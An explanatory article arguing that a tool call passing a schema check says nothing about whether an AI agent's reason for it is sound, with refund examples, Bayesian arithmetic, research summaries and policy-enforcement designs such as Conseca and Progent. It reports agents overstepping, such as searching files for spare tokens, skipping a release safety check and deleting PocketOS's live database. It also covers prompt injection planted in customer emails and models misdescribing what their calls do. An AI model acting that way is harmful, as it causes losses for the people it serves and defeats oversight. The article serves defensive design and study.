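# Why a valid tool call does not show that an AI agent's intent is sound

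## What a tool call is and what a schema check tests

An AI agent is a program that works through a task by having a large language model, a system trained to produce text, pick actions for other software to carry out. The model requests each action with a *tool call*, a structured request to run a named tool with given values, such as "issue_refund, order A-10482, $40". Before the tool runs, software usually checks that the request has the right form. OpenAI gave developers tool calls as a standard product feature in June 2023 (*Function calling and other API updates*, 2023), and model vendors have since made the form of a call very reliable.

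A schema check tests only the form of a call. A refund call looks the same whether the user wanted the refund, a stranger slipped an instruction into an email the agent read, or the agent misunderstood the job.

### The loop

In an invented example, a support worker at an online shop asks an agent to refund a customer for a kettle that arrived cracked in order A-10482. The agent works in a loop and has tools for looking up orders, opening customers' emails and issuing refunds.

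1. The shop's program sends the model the worker's request and a list of the tools, each with a name, a description in ordinary English and a specification of the values it takes.
2. The model outputs a tool call to look up order A-10482.
3. The program runs the lookup and adds the result to the conversation: a kettle at $40 and a toaster at $85.
4. The program sends the whole conversation back to the model, which outputs another call, this time to open the customer's email. The program adds the email's text as well.
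5. The model outputs a call to issue a refund. The program pays out the money and adds a confirmation.
6. The model outputs an ordinary sentence instead of a call, telling the worker about the refund, and the loop stops.

OpenAI's current guide for developers, *Function calling*, describes the same cycle in five steps and includes refunds for lost orders among its sample uses. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says in *How tool use works* that the model "never runs anything on its own." The model writes a request and somebody's code acts on it, so the shop's program can inspect the call and refuse it before it takes effect. But with tools that Anthropic runs on its own servers, such as web search, the developer normally sees the call only after it has run.

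The loop puts the customer's email in the same conversation as the worker's request, and the model produces its next call from all of that text.

### The schema

The specification of values in step 1 is a *schema*, and developers usually write it in a language called JSON Schema. (JSON is a plain-text format for labelled values.) For the refund tool it could look like this:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
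  "properties": {
    "order_id": { "type": "string", "pattern": "^A-[0-9]{5}$" },
    "amount":   { "type": "number", "minimum": 0.01, "maximum": 500 },
    "reason":   { "type": "string", "enum": ["damaged", "lost", "late"] }
  },
  "required": ["order_id", "amount", "reason"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

And here is a call that fits it:

```json
{
  "name": "issue_refund",
  "arguments": { "order_id": "A-10482", "amount": 40, "reason": "damaged" }
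}
```

A *schema check* compares the arguments in the call with the schema. The names must match, so a call with `refund_amount` in place of `amount` fails. A call with an undeclared field also fails, because of the schema's last line. All three required fields must be there. The word "forty" fails where the schema requires a number, because the types must match. The `enum` keyword lists the permitted values, which rules out "broken" as a reason. `minimum` and `maximum` set a range, so a refund of $5,000 fails. `pattern` sets a format for text, which for an order number is a capital A, a hyphen and five digits.

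JSON Schema (2020), the published standard, lists keywords of this sort under "A Vocabulary for Structural Validation". The check is limited to structure by design. IETF's *JSON Schema* (2026), a draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force, allows software to validate JSON "without I/O", meaning without fetching anything from a file, a database or a network. That makes the check fast, but it also means the check cannot determine whether order A-10482 exists, what the kettle cost, or what the worker typed.

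OpenAI tells developers to describe when to use each function and when not to, and the model receives that description along with the schema. The shop could write "refund only the items that a member of staff has named" in its description. But the schema check doesn't test whether a call follows that instruction, so a call that violates it can still pass.

### Strict mode

An application can run the schema check on a finished call and return an error if the call fails. *Strict mode* enforces the schema while the model is still writing, so the model can only produce output that fits.

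A language model writes one token (a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark) at a time, and at each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Normally any token can come next, but OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) describes how the company rules some out. Its software first converts the schema into a grammar, a set of rules for which text can follow which. Then, after every token, it works out which tokens the grammar allows next and sets the probability of all the others to zero. In the refund call, once the model has written the opening quotation mark of the reason, it can only choose a token that starts "damaged", "lost" or "late".

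In symbols, if *p(t)* is the model's probability for token *t*, and *V* is the set of tokens that the grammar allows at that point, the software draws the next token from

p′(t) = p(t) / Σ<sub>u∈V</sub> p(u) for t in V, and p′(t) = 0 for every other token.

The allowed tokens therefore keep their relative probabilities. If something in the customer's email has made "lost" more likely than "damaged", "lost" remains more likely, because both words are allowed.

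In OpenAI's own tests with complicated schemas in August 2024, gpt-4o-2024-08-06 matched the schema 100% of the time with the constraint on and 93% with training alone. The previous year's gpt-4-0613 scored under 40%. Newer models have replaced both, but the method is still in use, including at Anthropic.

OpenAI promises that strict mode makes calls "reliably adhere to the function schema" and recommends that developers always turn it on. Anthropic's *Strict tool use* guarantees that the arguments follow the schema and that the named tool exists. It gives the example of a booking system that needs a whole number of passengers. Without strict mode, Claude might supply the word "two" or the digit as text, but strict mode ensures that the call contains the number 2. Anthropic's *Troubleshooting tool use* lists parameters that don't exist in the schema as one symptom of leaving strict mode off.

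These guarantees have exceptions. If the model refuses a request on safety grounds or reaches its length limit partway through, the output may not fit the schema, and both companies tell developers to handle those cases. According to Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, Claude may also get the capitalization of an `enum` value wrong without an error. Anthropic's strict mode does not support numeric ranges, so submitting the refund schema above, with its maximum of 500, would return an error, and the shop would have to remove the limit and check the amount in its own code. OpenAI enforces ranges, except on fine-tuned models, which customers have adapted with further training.

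Whether strict mode is on depends on settings that are easy to overlook. OpenAI's newer interface converts each schema to a form compatible with strict mode where possible and otherwise falls back to "best effort", while the older one leaves strict mode off unless the developer turns it on. Anthropic allows at most 20 strict tools per request and suggests that developers who reach its complexity limits reserve strict mode for tools where a malformed call would do real damage.

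Some tools have no schema to enforce. OpenAI lets developers define custom tools that take free text, and one of its samples runs whatever Python code the model writes. That tool accepts a line that deletes the order database just as it accepts a line that prints "hello world".

### Right form, wrong value

None of these companies claims that a well-formed call will contain the right values. OpenAI said in the 2024 announcement that the model could still make mistakes inside the JSON, such as a wrong step in an equation. Its current documentation repeats that caveat and adds that the model may make values up when the input has nothing to do with the schema, because it always tries to fit the schema.

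Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* gives an example in which a user asks about the weather without naming a place, the weather tool requires a location, and Claude fills in "New York, NY". Anthropic reports that its Opus models are much more likely than its Sonnet models to notice the missing information and ask for it. Google's *Structured outputs* guide for its Gemini models tells developers that correct JSON "does not guarantee the values are semantically correct" and that they should always validate the output in their own code.

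A required field can lead a model to guess. The refund tool requires an `amount`, so any refund call has to contain a number. If the order lookup had failed and the model had no price to go on, any figure from one cent to $500 would still pass. A shop could add a fixed rule that no refund may exceed the price of the item, but such a rule (an *argument policy*) checks more than form and needs information that the schema doesn't have.

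### Three questions about one call

People tend to conflate three things when they describe a tool call as "valid". *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents* (Sigdel and Baral, 2026) provides useful terms for separating them. The paper's definitions are more useful than its results, because its experiment was a pilot on one very small model that completed none of its tasks.

Sigdel and Baral use "interface validity" for whether a call is well formed, which a schema check can settle. Execution validity is whether the call can run, which depends on the state of the world at that moment. For example, a well-formed call can name an order that doesn't exist. The refund then fails, and the program reports the failure to the model, which can try something else. Sigdel and Baral use "semantic misuse" for calls that fit the schema but are unproductive or don't fit the task. Judging this requires knowing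 what the worker wanted, which is in neither the schema nor the order database.

Here are six calls that the shop's agent might make after the worker's request about the kettle.

| Order | Amount | Reason | Well formed? | Can it run? | Does it serve the request? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-10482 | "forty" | damaged | No | – | – |
| A-99999 | $40 | damaged | Yes | No, there is no such order | – |
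| A-10482 | $40 | damaged | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A-20977 | $480 | lost | Yes | Yes | No, a line in the email asked for it |
| A-10482 | $125 | damaged | Yes | Yes | No, the worker meant only the kettle |
| A-10311 | $15 | late | Yes | Yes | Only in part, and nobody authorised it |

The $40 refund for the kettle has *sound intent* because the agent makes the call to do what the user asked for and authorised. The phrase describes what led to the call, not the model's inner life. A wasteful call can also have sound intent. Sigdel and Baral count a repeated search that finds nothing new as semantic misuse, but the agent may still be working on what the user asked for.

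The $480 refund resulted from *prompt injection*, in which someone plants text in material the agent reads to redirect it from the user's task. The customer's email ended with a line telling the agent to refund order A-20977 in full. When OpenAI announced function calling in June 2023, it pointed to a demonstration that untrusted data from a tool's output could make a model take unintended actions. It advised developers to use only trusted tools and to have users confirm steps with real-world impact, such as purchases.

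The $125 refund comes from a *misread goal*, with no interference from anyone. The agent sincerely pursued a task other than the one the worker meant, and refunded the price of the whole order, including the toaster. The $15 refund is an *overeager action*, a step that serves the user's goal but goes beyond what the user authorised. The email mentioned that an earlier order had come late, and the agent refunded the shipping fee on that one too. The worker might well have agreed to this if asked.

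A check meant to catch calls like these can go wrong in two ways. Its *miss rate* is the share of unsound or dangerous calls that it lets through (the false-negative rate, or one minus recall). Its *false-block rate* is the share of acceptable calls that it stops (the false-positive rate). Suppose the agent makes 1,000 refund calls, 20 of them unsound, and a check stops 15 of those 20 along with 49 of the 980 acceptable ones. The miss rate is 5/20, or 25%. The false-block rate is only 49/980, or 5%, but about three quarters of the refunds the check stopped were acceptable, and someone has to sort them out. If strict mode has already forced all 1,000 calls into the right form, a schema check stops none of the acceptable refunds and misses all 20 of the unsound ones.

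## Why a valid call is no evidence of a sound reason

In the table of six refund calls, every unsound call differed from the sound one in its order number or amount, so a check against the shop's records might have caught some of them. But an unsound call can also be identical to a sound one, and then inspecting the call won't help.

### One call, three histories

Suppose the same shop sells a lamp for $64.50, and a customer writes in to say that the lamp in order 7316 arrived broken. The agent makes this call (the schema requires five digits, hence the extra zero):

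```json
{
  "name": "issue_refund",
  "arguments": { "order_id": "A-07316", "amount": 64.50, "reason": "damaged" }
}
```

In short, `issue_refund(order 7316, 64.50)`. At least three conversations could lead to it:

- (a) A worker typed "Please refund order 7316, the lamp came broken." The agent did so.
- (b) A worker typed "Summarise the ticket for order 7316." The ticket contains the customer's message, which ends with a line instructing any AI assistant to refund the order in full. The agent followed that line.
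- (c) A worker typed "Sort out order 7316," meaning that the agent should send a new lamp. The agent took it to mean a refund.

The agent's intent is sound only in history (a). In (b) it follows a prompt injection, and in (c) it has misread the goal. Yet the shop's rules permit the refund in all three, because the lamp arrived broken, the customer complained in time, and the $64.50 refund equals the lamp's price.

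A check that sees only the call gets the same input in all three histories, so it returns the same verdict. If it passes the call, it misses two unsound refunds, and if it blocks the call, it stops the refund that the worker asked for. Replacing the schema check with a longer rulebook or a more capable model doesn't help if the input stays the same. Access to the order database doesn't help either, since the database holds the same facts about order 7316 each time. Even a check that decided at random would pass all three calls at the same rate.

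*How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how Anthropic ran into this problem with its monitor, a second model that judges each of the agent's calls before it runs. A version that received only the calls let the fewest dangerous actions through, but it also blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

So the information that distinguishes the three histories has to come from outside the call. For (b), the worker's message is enough, because summarising a ticket doesn't require paying out money. History (c) is harder, because "Sort out order 7316" could mean a refund, and a careful colleague who read the whole conversation might also have guessed wrong. A customer message asking for a new lamp would be a hint. Without one, only the worker knows what they meant, and the agent would have to ask.

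The shop's rules set out which refunds its workers *may* make, but leave the workers to decide which ones to make. An injected instruction takes that decision away from them, and whoever writes the instruction can choose the permitted call that suits them best. This matters little when only $64.50 is at stake. The customer in (b) had a broken lamp and would probably have got the money back anyway, and in (c) the worker can apologise and send the lamp after all. But the same problem can do much more harm in other settings, for instance when an agent is allowed to delete files.

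### What passing does to the odds

A schema check could still provide some evidence if unsound calls failed it more often than sound ones. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the size of the effect:

odds of unsound after passing = prior odds of unsound × P(pass | unsound) / P(pass | sound)

The odds are the number of unsound calls for every sound one. P(pass | unsound), the chance that an unsound call passes, is the miss rate, and P(pass | sound) is one minus the false-block rate. A useful check makes the ratio of the first to the second small. The hypothetical check at the end of the previous section had a miss rate of 25% and a false-block rate of 5%, so its ratio was 0.25/0.95, or about 0.26. If 1 in 1,000 calls were unsound before the check, about 1 in 3,800 of the calls that passed would be unsound.

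In strict mode, every call fits the schema, apart from the exceptions that vendors list. The probability that a call is valid is therefore 1 whether the agent's reason for it is sound or unsound. The ratio of these two probabilities is also 1, so validity is no evidence about the reason. If 1 in 1,000 calls has an unsound reason, the chance that a call has one is still 1 in 1,000 after it passes the check.

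Without strict mode the ratio may differ from 1, but probably not by much. Suppose that 97% of unsound calls and 99% of sound calls pass, perhaps because an agent that has lost track of its task also makes more mistakes in the fields. Out of a million calls, 1,000 are unsound, and 970 of those pass along with 989,010 sound ones. About 1 in 1,020 passing calls is then unsound, compared with 1 in 1,000 of all calls, so the shop learns almost nothing about its agent's reasons from the check.

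Passing the check could also raise the risk that a call is unsound. An attacker who plants an instruction can spell out the order number, the amount and the permitted reason, while an honest worker may type something vague and leave the agent to fill in the details. If 99% of unsound calls passed and only 97% of sound ones did, the risk for a call that passed would be slightly higher, at about 1 in 980.

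All these percentages are invented. None of the experiments described below measured pass rates separately for sound and unsound calls, so the true ratio for any real system is unknown. But the formula does show that passing the check becomes less informative as models improve. When models often got the form of a call wrong, a valid call was at least a sign that the model had taken in the tool's documentation, but now nearly every call is well formed.

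### Where "nothing" is too strong

A valid call can still rule out some harmful actions. Suppose the refund tool had a field for where to send the money. If that field accepted any text, an attacker could inject an instruction to send the refund to their own bank account. If the schema permitted only "original card" and "store credit", no valid call could send money to a stranger.

An `enum` of permitted account numbers in the schema limits what a call can do, but it doesn't show whether the agent's reason for the call is sound. In strict mode, a hijacked agent cannot write the attacker's account number, so it writes one of the permitted values, and that call passes. The share of unsound calls stays the same, but each one can do less harm.

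A failed check can also be more informative than a passed one. With the pass rates above, 3% of unsound calls fail and 1% of sound ones do, so a failure triples the odds that a call is unsound, from about 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 334. An undeclared field such as `skip_approval: true` should raise more suspicion than a misspelt field name, which is probably a slip, because it suggests that the agent was trying to do something the tool's owner had not offered.

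Strict mode prevents undeclared fields, so it also removes this warning sign. The trade-off is usually worthwhile for calls that work. But with strict mode on, the absence of odd fields in the logs is no evidence that the agent's intent is sound.

The *values* in a call may be evidence of an unsound reason even when its form isn't. If injected instructions mostly asked for $480 and workers seldom refunded more than $100, a $480 refund would warrant review. The schema check would still accept it because $480 is within the allowed range. A rule that flags unusual amounts could catch it, until attackers learned to request ordinary amounts such as $64.50.

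### How agents come to make unsound calls

Planted text and misunderstandings are not the only sources of unsound calls. Anthropic gives four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action.

1. *Overeager behaviour.* The agent tries to help but oversteps, like the one that refunded a shipping fee unasked. It might use a password or access token that it happened to find, or delete something that seemed to be in the way.
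2. *Honest mistakes.* The agent misjudges how far an action reaches. It might take a shared resource for a test copy, or somebody else's work for its own.
3. *Prompt injection.* History (b) is an example.
4. *A misaligned model.* The agent pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote that it did not currently see this in practice, though it evaluates every model it releases for it.

History (c) differs slightly from Anthropic's honest mistakes because the agent in (c) knows exactly what a refund does but is wrong about what the worker wants. The fourth cause could produce a fourth history behind the same call, since an agent that had come to value closing tickets as an end in itself might refund the lamp because a refund ends the conversation fastest.

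Anthropic considers overeager behaviour tricky to catch because there is no hostile reasoning to find. The action looks like ordinary problem-solving that has gone past what the user authorised. Anthropic also argues that the defence is the same in all four cases, which is to block the action. That is true once someone has identified the action as dangerous, but identifying it often depends on what the user authorised, which is again the problem of the three histories.

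The company keeps an internal log of such incidents, and most of the published examples involve uncertainty about what a short request covered. One user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on a program's code, and copies of it may exist on both the programmer's machine and a shared server. The agent listed the branches on the server, wrote a pattern to match the old ones and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the local copies, but the delete command would have the same form whether or not they did.

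Another user said "cancel my job". The agent queried the computing cluster, picked the job with the closest matching name and tried to delete it, although that job could have belonged to someone else. The job's identifier was real, so the call was well formed and could run, but the agent had no assurance that this was the job the user meant.

In other cases the agent worked around an obstacle. One agent hit an authentication error and began searching settings files for other access tokens. When a safety check failed before a software release, another agent tried again with an option that skips the check. Agents have also uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal cluster and attempted to restructure a live database. Many of these actions were shell commands, which are lines of free text that the computer executes, so a schema check would have had almost nothing to test.

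Anthropic adapted some of these cases to illustrate what its monitor model should block, and it doesn't say how many ordinary sessions there were for each one. The cases show how such calls happen, but not how often.

The best-reported case of 2026 resembles the search for spare tokens. In April, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. According to VPNCentral's *Claude-powered Cursor agent deleted PocketOS production database in 9 seconds*, the agent was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes, when its credentials failed to match. It found an access token for Railway, the company's cloud provider, in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume that held live data.

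A single call deleted PocketOS's database. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the call also wiped the volume's backups and that the outage lasted 30 hours. Railway's servers received a working token and a request they could carry out, but neither showed that nobody at PocketOS wanted the deletion. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, who is the source for most of the press coverage, blamed "systemic failures" rather than a single bad command. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* notes that PocketOS let the agent work on live infrastructure instead of keeping it strictly in a test environment. With narrower access, the same faulty reasoning would have done less damage.

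Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*, covers another incident, in which an agent reportedly deleted the final cut of a Swedish reality competition in the autumn. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents caused harm with no attacker involved. Cyera sells security software for AI systems, so it has an interest in a high number. Even a perfect count of accidents, though, would not give the share of valid calls that are unsound.

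### Measuring the gap between form and reason

In *HALLPERM*, Alam, Ahad and colleagues tried to measure the gap using six invented tools. For five of them, they hid risky options from the model but had the server silently accept them. The tool for running code, for instance, declared only a field for the code, but the server would also have accepted `sandbox=false`, which turns off the isolation between a program and the rest of the machine. The sixth tool, a weather lookup, had no risky options and served as a control.

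The team tested 16 models on each tool with four wordings of the task and two sets of background instructions, for a total of 768 instances. They measured how often a call contained a risky undeclared field. They also measured what they call the "semantic risk rate", which is how often the model's accompanying prose claimed or implied a privilege it did not have.

The first figure was 0.78% (six of 768 calls). The second was 65.95%, ranging from zero for the weather tool to 100% for the code tool. In one case the team asked Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, to run some code outside the sandbox. The model made a valid call containing only the code and wrote that the code would run outside the sandbox, but it would have run inside.

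Alam and colleagues conclude that models look compliant while expressing unsafe intent. Their results don't really support that, because the prompts asked for the missing privilege. One told the model to run code outside the sandbox, and another to send a copy of a chat "without the other person knowing." Half of the runs also told the model to try to accomplish the task with the tool even if the tool lacked the necessary option. A model that then promises to comply may be doing exactly what its user wanted. The model is wrong about what the tool can do, and the tool's owner never allowed the action, but that is a different problem from history (b) or (c).

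There is some doubt about the scoring. A filter picked out replies with phrases such as "bypass" or "admin access", and a second model, GPT-4o-mini, decided which of those replies really claimed a privilege. The score depends heavily on GPT-4o-mini's judgment, because a reply explaining that the tool *cannot* bypass the sandbox also contains the word "bypass". Its decisions agreed well with human labels on a sample of 100 replies (a kappa of 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement). The score also covers instances in which the tested model refused or made no call, so it is not the share of valid calls made for unsound reasons. Each configuration ran once, and no tool executed anything.

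The second set of background instructions told models to use only declared fields and to inform the user if those weren't enough. Risky undeclared fields fell from 0.93% to 0.60%, a difference of roughly one call, which Alam and colleagues present as a reduction of about 35%. The semantic risk rate rose from 64.6% to 67.3%.

The experiment shows that a model can follow the schema and still give a false account of what its call will do. Strict mode would have prevented the six calls with undeclared fields, but it would not have changed what the model wrote about its calls.

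### What remains when the form is right

If better schemas also led to better choices, form would be some evidence of judgement. The pilot by Sigdel and Baral is the most direct test of this, though a very weak one. They gave a model the same information about its tools either as prose, as a JSON schema, or as a JSON schema with detailed error messages. The model had to diagnose faults in a simulated software system within 3, 5, 8 or 12 steps.

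The agent made an average of 5.39 malformed calls per run with prose and 3.72 with a schema. But well-formed calls that didn't fit the task rose from an average of 0.93 to 3.03. The detailed error messages changed neither average.

A malformed call fails before anyone can judge its purpose, so fixing the form of a bad call moves it from the first column to the second. The decrease of 1.67 in the first column and the increase of 2.10 in the second fit this explanation fairly well, so they don't show that schemas make models choose worse. However, the model, a half-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, never completed a task. The pilot illustrates how errors can move between categories, but its figures should not be applied to agents in actual use.

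Larger studies of tool errors have the opposite limitation. They cover capable models but do not vary the schema. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Tool-Use in the Wild*, built 1,024 tasks modelled on real users' conversations, in which people leave things out, change the subject and ask for several things at once. They ran 57 models on them and sorted the failures by type. These are the shares for four well-known models, with several categories, such as wrongly refusing a task, left out:

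| Share of each model's failures | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong type or invented parameter | 12.1% | 9.9% | 7.6% | 9.4% |
| Right type, wrong value | 6.5% | 14.8% | 10.5% | 12.1% |
| Wrong tool or missing information | 13.1% | 19.6% | 7.8% | 24.1% |
| Redundant call | 31.7% | 16.4% | 16.7% | 17.8% |

A schema check is meant to catch roughly the errors in the first row, and wrong types alone account for under 4% of failures in every model. GPT-5 failed 521 of the 1,024 tasks. Six or seven of these failures came from a value of the wrong type, and 165 came from calls the task didn't need. Yu and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty has moved from syntax to understanding what the user wants.

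The split is less clear than it looks in the table, because another category, "call errors", makes up 10% of GPT-5's failures and could include some malformed calls. These models date from 2025, and newer ones make fewer mistakes of most kinds. The percentages are shares of *failures*, so they don't give the chance that any particular valid call is wrong.

Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, do report errors as shares of all responses, and errors of form look more important there. They tested 18 open models on 750 short, clearly specified tasks each. The best, watt-tool-70B, got 91.2% right. In another 4.4%, it made an error that a schema check or strict mode could address, such as broken syntax or a missing parameter. In the remaining 4.4%, it supplied a wrong value of the right type or made an unnecessary call. On these tasks, eliminating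 every error of form would still have left about half of this model's errors.

Yeats and colleagues note that wrong values and unnecessary calls are hard to detect by conventional means, so they trained a simple classifier, known as a probe, to predict whether a call was wrong from the numbers inside the model at the moment it finishes writing the call. For models with 70 billion parameters, a probe set to catch 90% of wrong calls also flagged about 34% of correct ones.

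The study didn't test unsound calls. If a probe did equally well on them, the ratio in the odds formula would be 0.10/0.66, or about 0.15, and a prior of 1 in 1,000 would fall to about 1 in 6,600. That would be a real improvement over a schema check, though the probe would also stop a third of good calls. But an agent that follows a planted instruction may fill in every field correctly, and a probe trained to detect mistakes might not flag the call.

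There is also evidence that even strong models still make malformed tool calls. In *AgentEscapeBench*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models on escape-room puzzles in which the output of one unfamiliar tool becomes the input of the next. In puzzles with 20 linked tools and items, GPT-5 left out a required parameter an average of 10.9 times per puzzle, over about 120 tool calls. MiniMax-M2 did so 13.4 times. A schema check would catch many errors for a developer who used either model in an unfamiliar setting without strict mode.

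These counts don't contradict the vendors' guarantees, because the models were working from descriptions rather than under a schema that the software enforces. The agents had to look up many tools' parameters as they played, and the game's server checked them afterwards. The problem is also becoming less common. The later GPT-5.4 left out only 1.1 required parameters per puzzle, and Claude Opus 4.6 left out 0.3.

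Yet well-formed calls were a poor guide to how well a model solved the puzzles. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro omitted 1.3 parameters per puzzle, almost as few as GPT-5.4, but it solved 15% of the 20-part puzzles and GPT-5.4 solved 53%. Guo and colleagues also traced where the values in each call came from. Claude Opus 4.6 almost never left a required field empty, but when a tool depended on earlier results, it supplied values from the right ones only 48% of the time.

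## First view: limit what any call can do

One view is that if a call doesn't reveal why the agent made it, the shop should stop trying to find out. It should instead decide in advance what its agent may do, enforce those limits in ordinary code, and accept that the agent will make some permitted calls for bad reasons. An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly says that code should check every proposed action against a fixed policy before it runs, "regardless of why the agent proposed it."

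This view assumes that someone will eventually fool the model. An attacker can reword a planted instruction endlessly, so detecting it is an open-ended problem, while checking whether a payment exceeds a limit has a definite answer. In O'Reilly's example, a purchasing agent is allowed to approve invoices of up to $50,000 from registered vendors, and a human must sign off on anything above $10,000. If a planted instruction leads the agent to try to approve a $1.2 million invoice, the code rejects the call regardless of how the instruction was worded.

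Nothing in an email can change a fixed rule. The rule also gives the same result for the same call every time, so the shop can test it before relying on it. It works the same way for all four causes that Anthropic lists.

*Before the Tool Call* (2026) calls the gap between what agents can do and what they should do "an authorization problem, not an alignment problem". It compares today's agents to early multi-user computers that lacked proper access controls. The comparison fits the deleted PocketOS database better than the lamp refund, because the shop's rules permit the refund.

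### What an argument policy can check

An argument policy can use the order database, the worker's account or a record of earlier calls. *Agents as Software* (Barke and Murali, 2026), an essay on applying programming-language methods to agents, gives the example of a rule that a refund may not exceed the order's total. That rule would still allow the $125 refund in the kettle example, because it equals the order's total.

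Here are some rules the shop could adopt, and what they would do to the unsound refunds in the kettle example.

| Rule | What the code looks up | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Refund no more than the price of the item reported damaged | Order and damage report | Stops the $125 refund |
| Refund only orders placed by the customer whose ticket is open | Customer record | Stops the $480 refund if the order is someone else's |
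| Refund no more than the worker could refund in person | Staff account | Stops the $480 refund if the worker's limit is $100 |
| Refund no more than $1,000 a day in total | Running total | Limits repeated refunds |

None of these rules stops the $15 shipping refund, because it is small, it goes to the right customer, and the earlier order was late.

The rule about the worker's own limit reflects a general principle. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes an agent's permission as part of the user's authority, handed over for one task and subject to the organisation's rules. O'Reilly suggests going further and giving the agent no standing access to anything dangerous. Each permitted action would instead get a credential that expires immediately afterwards. If PocketOS had worked that way, the spare token its agent found would probably have been useless.

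### A refund before the return

Some rules depend on what has already happened. Barke and Murali give the example of an agent handling order 4821. A *runtime monitor*, a program that tracks the agent's calls and their results, keeps a list of established facts and steps still required.

1. The agent looks up the order. The monitor records that the order exists and that the user has logged in.
2. The agent checks the return policy. The monitor now has the return's status as "not_shipped", and it has one outstanding requirement, which is to verify that the return has arrived before any refund.
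3. The agent calls `issue_refund` for 127. The call is well formed, but the rule requires the status "received", so the monitor blocks it and reports the mismatch to the agent.
4. The agent changes its plan and asks for confirmation of the return.

The monitor blocks the refund without needing to know why the agent rushed, and the explanation lets the agent carry on with the task. But Barke and Murali point out that an order can change after the agent reads it, so the monitor should record when it obtained each fact and sometimes require a fresh lookup. The essay proposes an approach but doesn't measure how well it works.

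The monitor would also let an unwanted refund through once the return had arrived, because "received" describes the parcel and doesn't show whether the user asked for the money back.

### The lamp again

The $64.50 refund for the lamp satisfies every rule in the table, assuming the worker may refund that much and the day's total isn't used up. So it still passes in all three histories.

What the shop gets is a limit on its losses. If each refund can be at most *m* dollars, the agent makes *n* refunds in a day, and the daily limit is *B*, then

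largest possible loss in a day = min(n × m, B).

If the schema's $500 maximum were the only limit, a planted instruction that sent an agent through 200 orders could make it pay out $100,000. The daily limit would reduce that to $1,000.

The limit holds only if all the agents share one running total. Zhou and Zhang describe a user who authorises an agent to buy one item. The agent passes the job to two others, each allowed to buy one, and they buy two without either exceeding its own limit. A retry after a timeout can cause the same problem if the first purchase went through. Zhou and Zhang propose checking the remaining allowance and reserving part of it in one indivisible step, so that two agents can't both claim the last item.

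### Rules written for one task

A refund desk does one kind of work, so its owner can write the rules once. Writing fixed rules for a general assistant is much harder. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, give the example of a `send_money` tool. The assistant needs the tool when the user says "refund the person who sent me money last week", but should never use it when the user asks for a summary of their inbox. A fixed rule has to permit the tool in both cases or in neither.

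In *Contextual Agent Security*, Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025) proposed writing a new policy for each request. In their system, Conseca, a language model reads the user's request, the tools' documentation and any other information the developer has marked as trusted, such as the user's contacts. It doesn't see the contents of emails or files, so instructions planted there can't influence the policy. For each tool, the model specifies whether the agent may use it and what the arguments must look like, and gives a human-readable reason. Ordinary code then enforces the policy.

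For the request "Get unread emails related to work and respond to any that are urgent", Conseca's sample policy lets the agent send email from Alice's account to addresses at work.com with "urgent" in the subject line, and it forbids deleting anything. But as printed, the recipient pattern would also accept an address at work.com.example.net, because it doesn't require the text to end after "work.com".

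Tsai and Bagdasarian tested a prototype on 20 computer tasks, five times each. The agent completed 14.0 tasks on average with no policy and 12.0 with Conseca. A strict fixed policy that blocked all changes reduced that to zero, since every task required writing something. A permissive fixed policy that banned only deletion allowed 12.2, but it also let the agent forward security emails because a planted message told it to. Conseca blocked the forwarding except when the user had asked the agent to carry out the tasks in urgent emails. This was a small test with a single planted message. According to UMass Amherst's *Bagdasarian's Contextual Agent Security Adopted in Google Cloud Gemini Enterprise*, Google's platform for business agents now includes a policy engine based on Conseca's design.

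Conseca writes its policy before the agent has learned anything, which is awkward when the request is "do what Alice's email says". *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) lets the policy change while the agent works. Its rules allow or forbid a tool when the arguments meet certain conditions. "Forbid" rules take priority, and Progent blocks any call that no rule covers. A language model drafts the first policy from the user's request and may propose changes as results come in.

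Those results can contain planted text, so Progent checks each proposed change with an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. Let *A(P)* be the set of calls that policy *P* allows. A change from *P* to *P′* is a narrowing if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

that is, if the new policy allows nothing that the old one didn't. Progent applies narrowings automatically. If the solver finds even one newly permitted call, the change is an expansion and needs approval. Suppose Alice's email asks for a summary on Slack, a workplace chat service. Permission to post there is an expansion, and restricting the posts to Alice afterwards is a narrowing. If another email then persuades the model to propose permission to send mail to a stranger, that is an expansion too, and somebody can refuse it.

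Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, travel and chat tasks with instructions planted in the material the agent reads. Successful attacks fell from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, where the agent completed about as many tasks as before, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on a second benchmark, Agent Security Bench. In these tests the system approved every policy expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the policies on AgentDojo, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of the policy changes were expansions, so the reviewer would have had few to check.

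*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees depend on correct policies and that planted text could cause an update to loosen them. The solver reliably detects when an update loosens a policy, but a person or a preset rule still has to decide whether the user would want that change.

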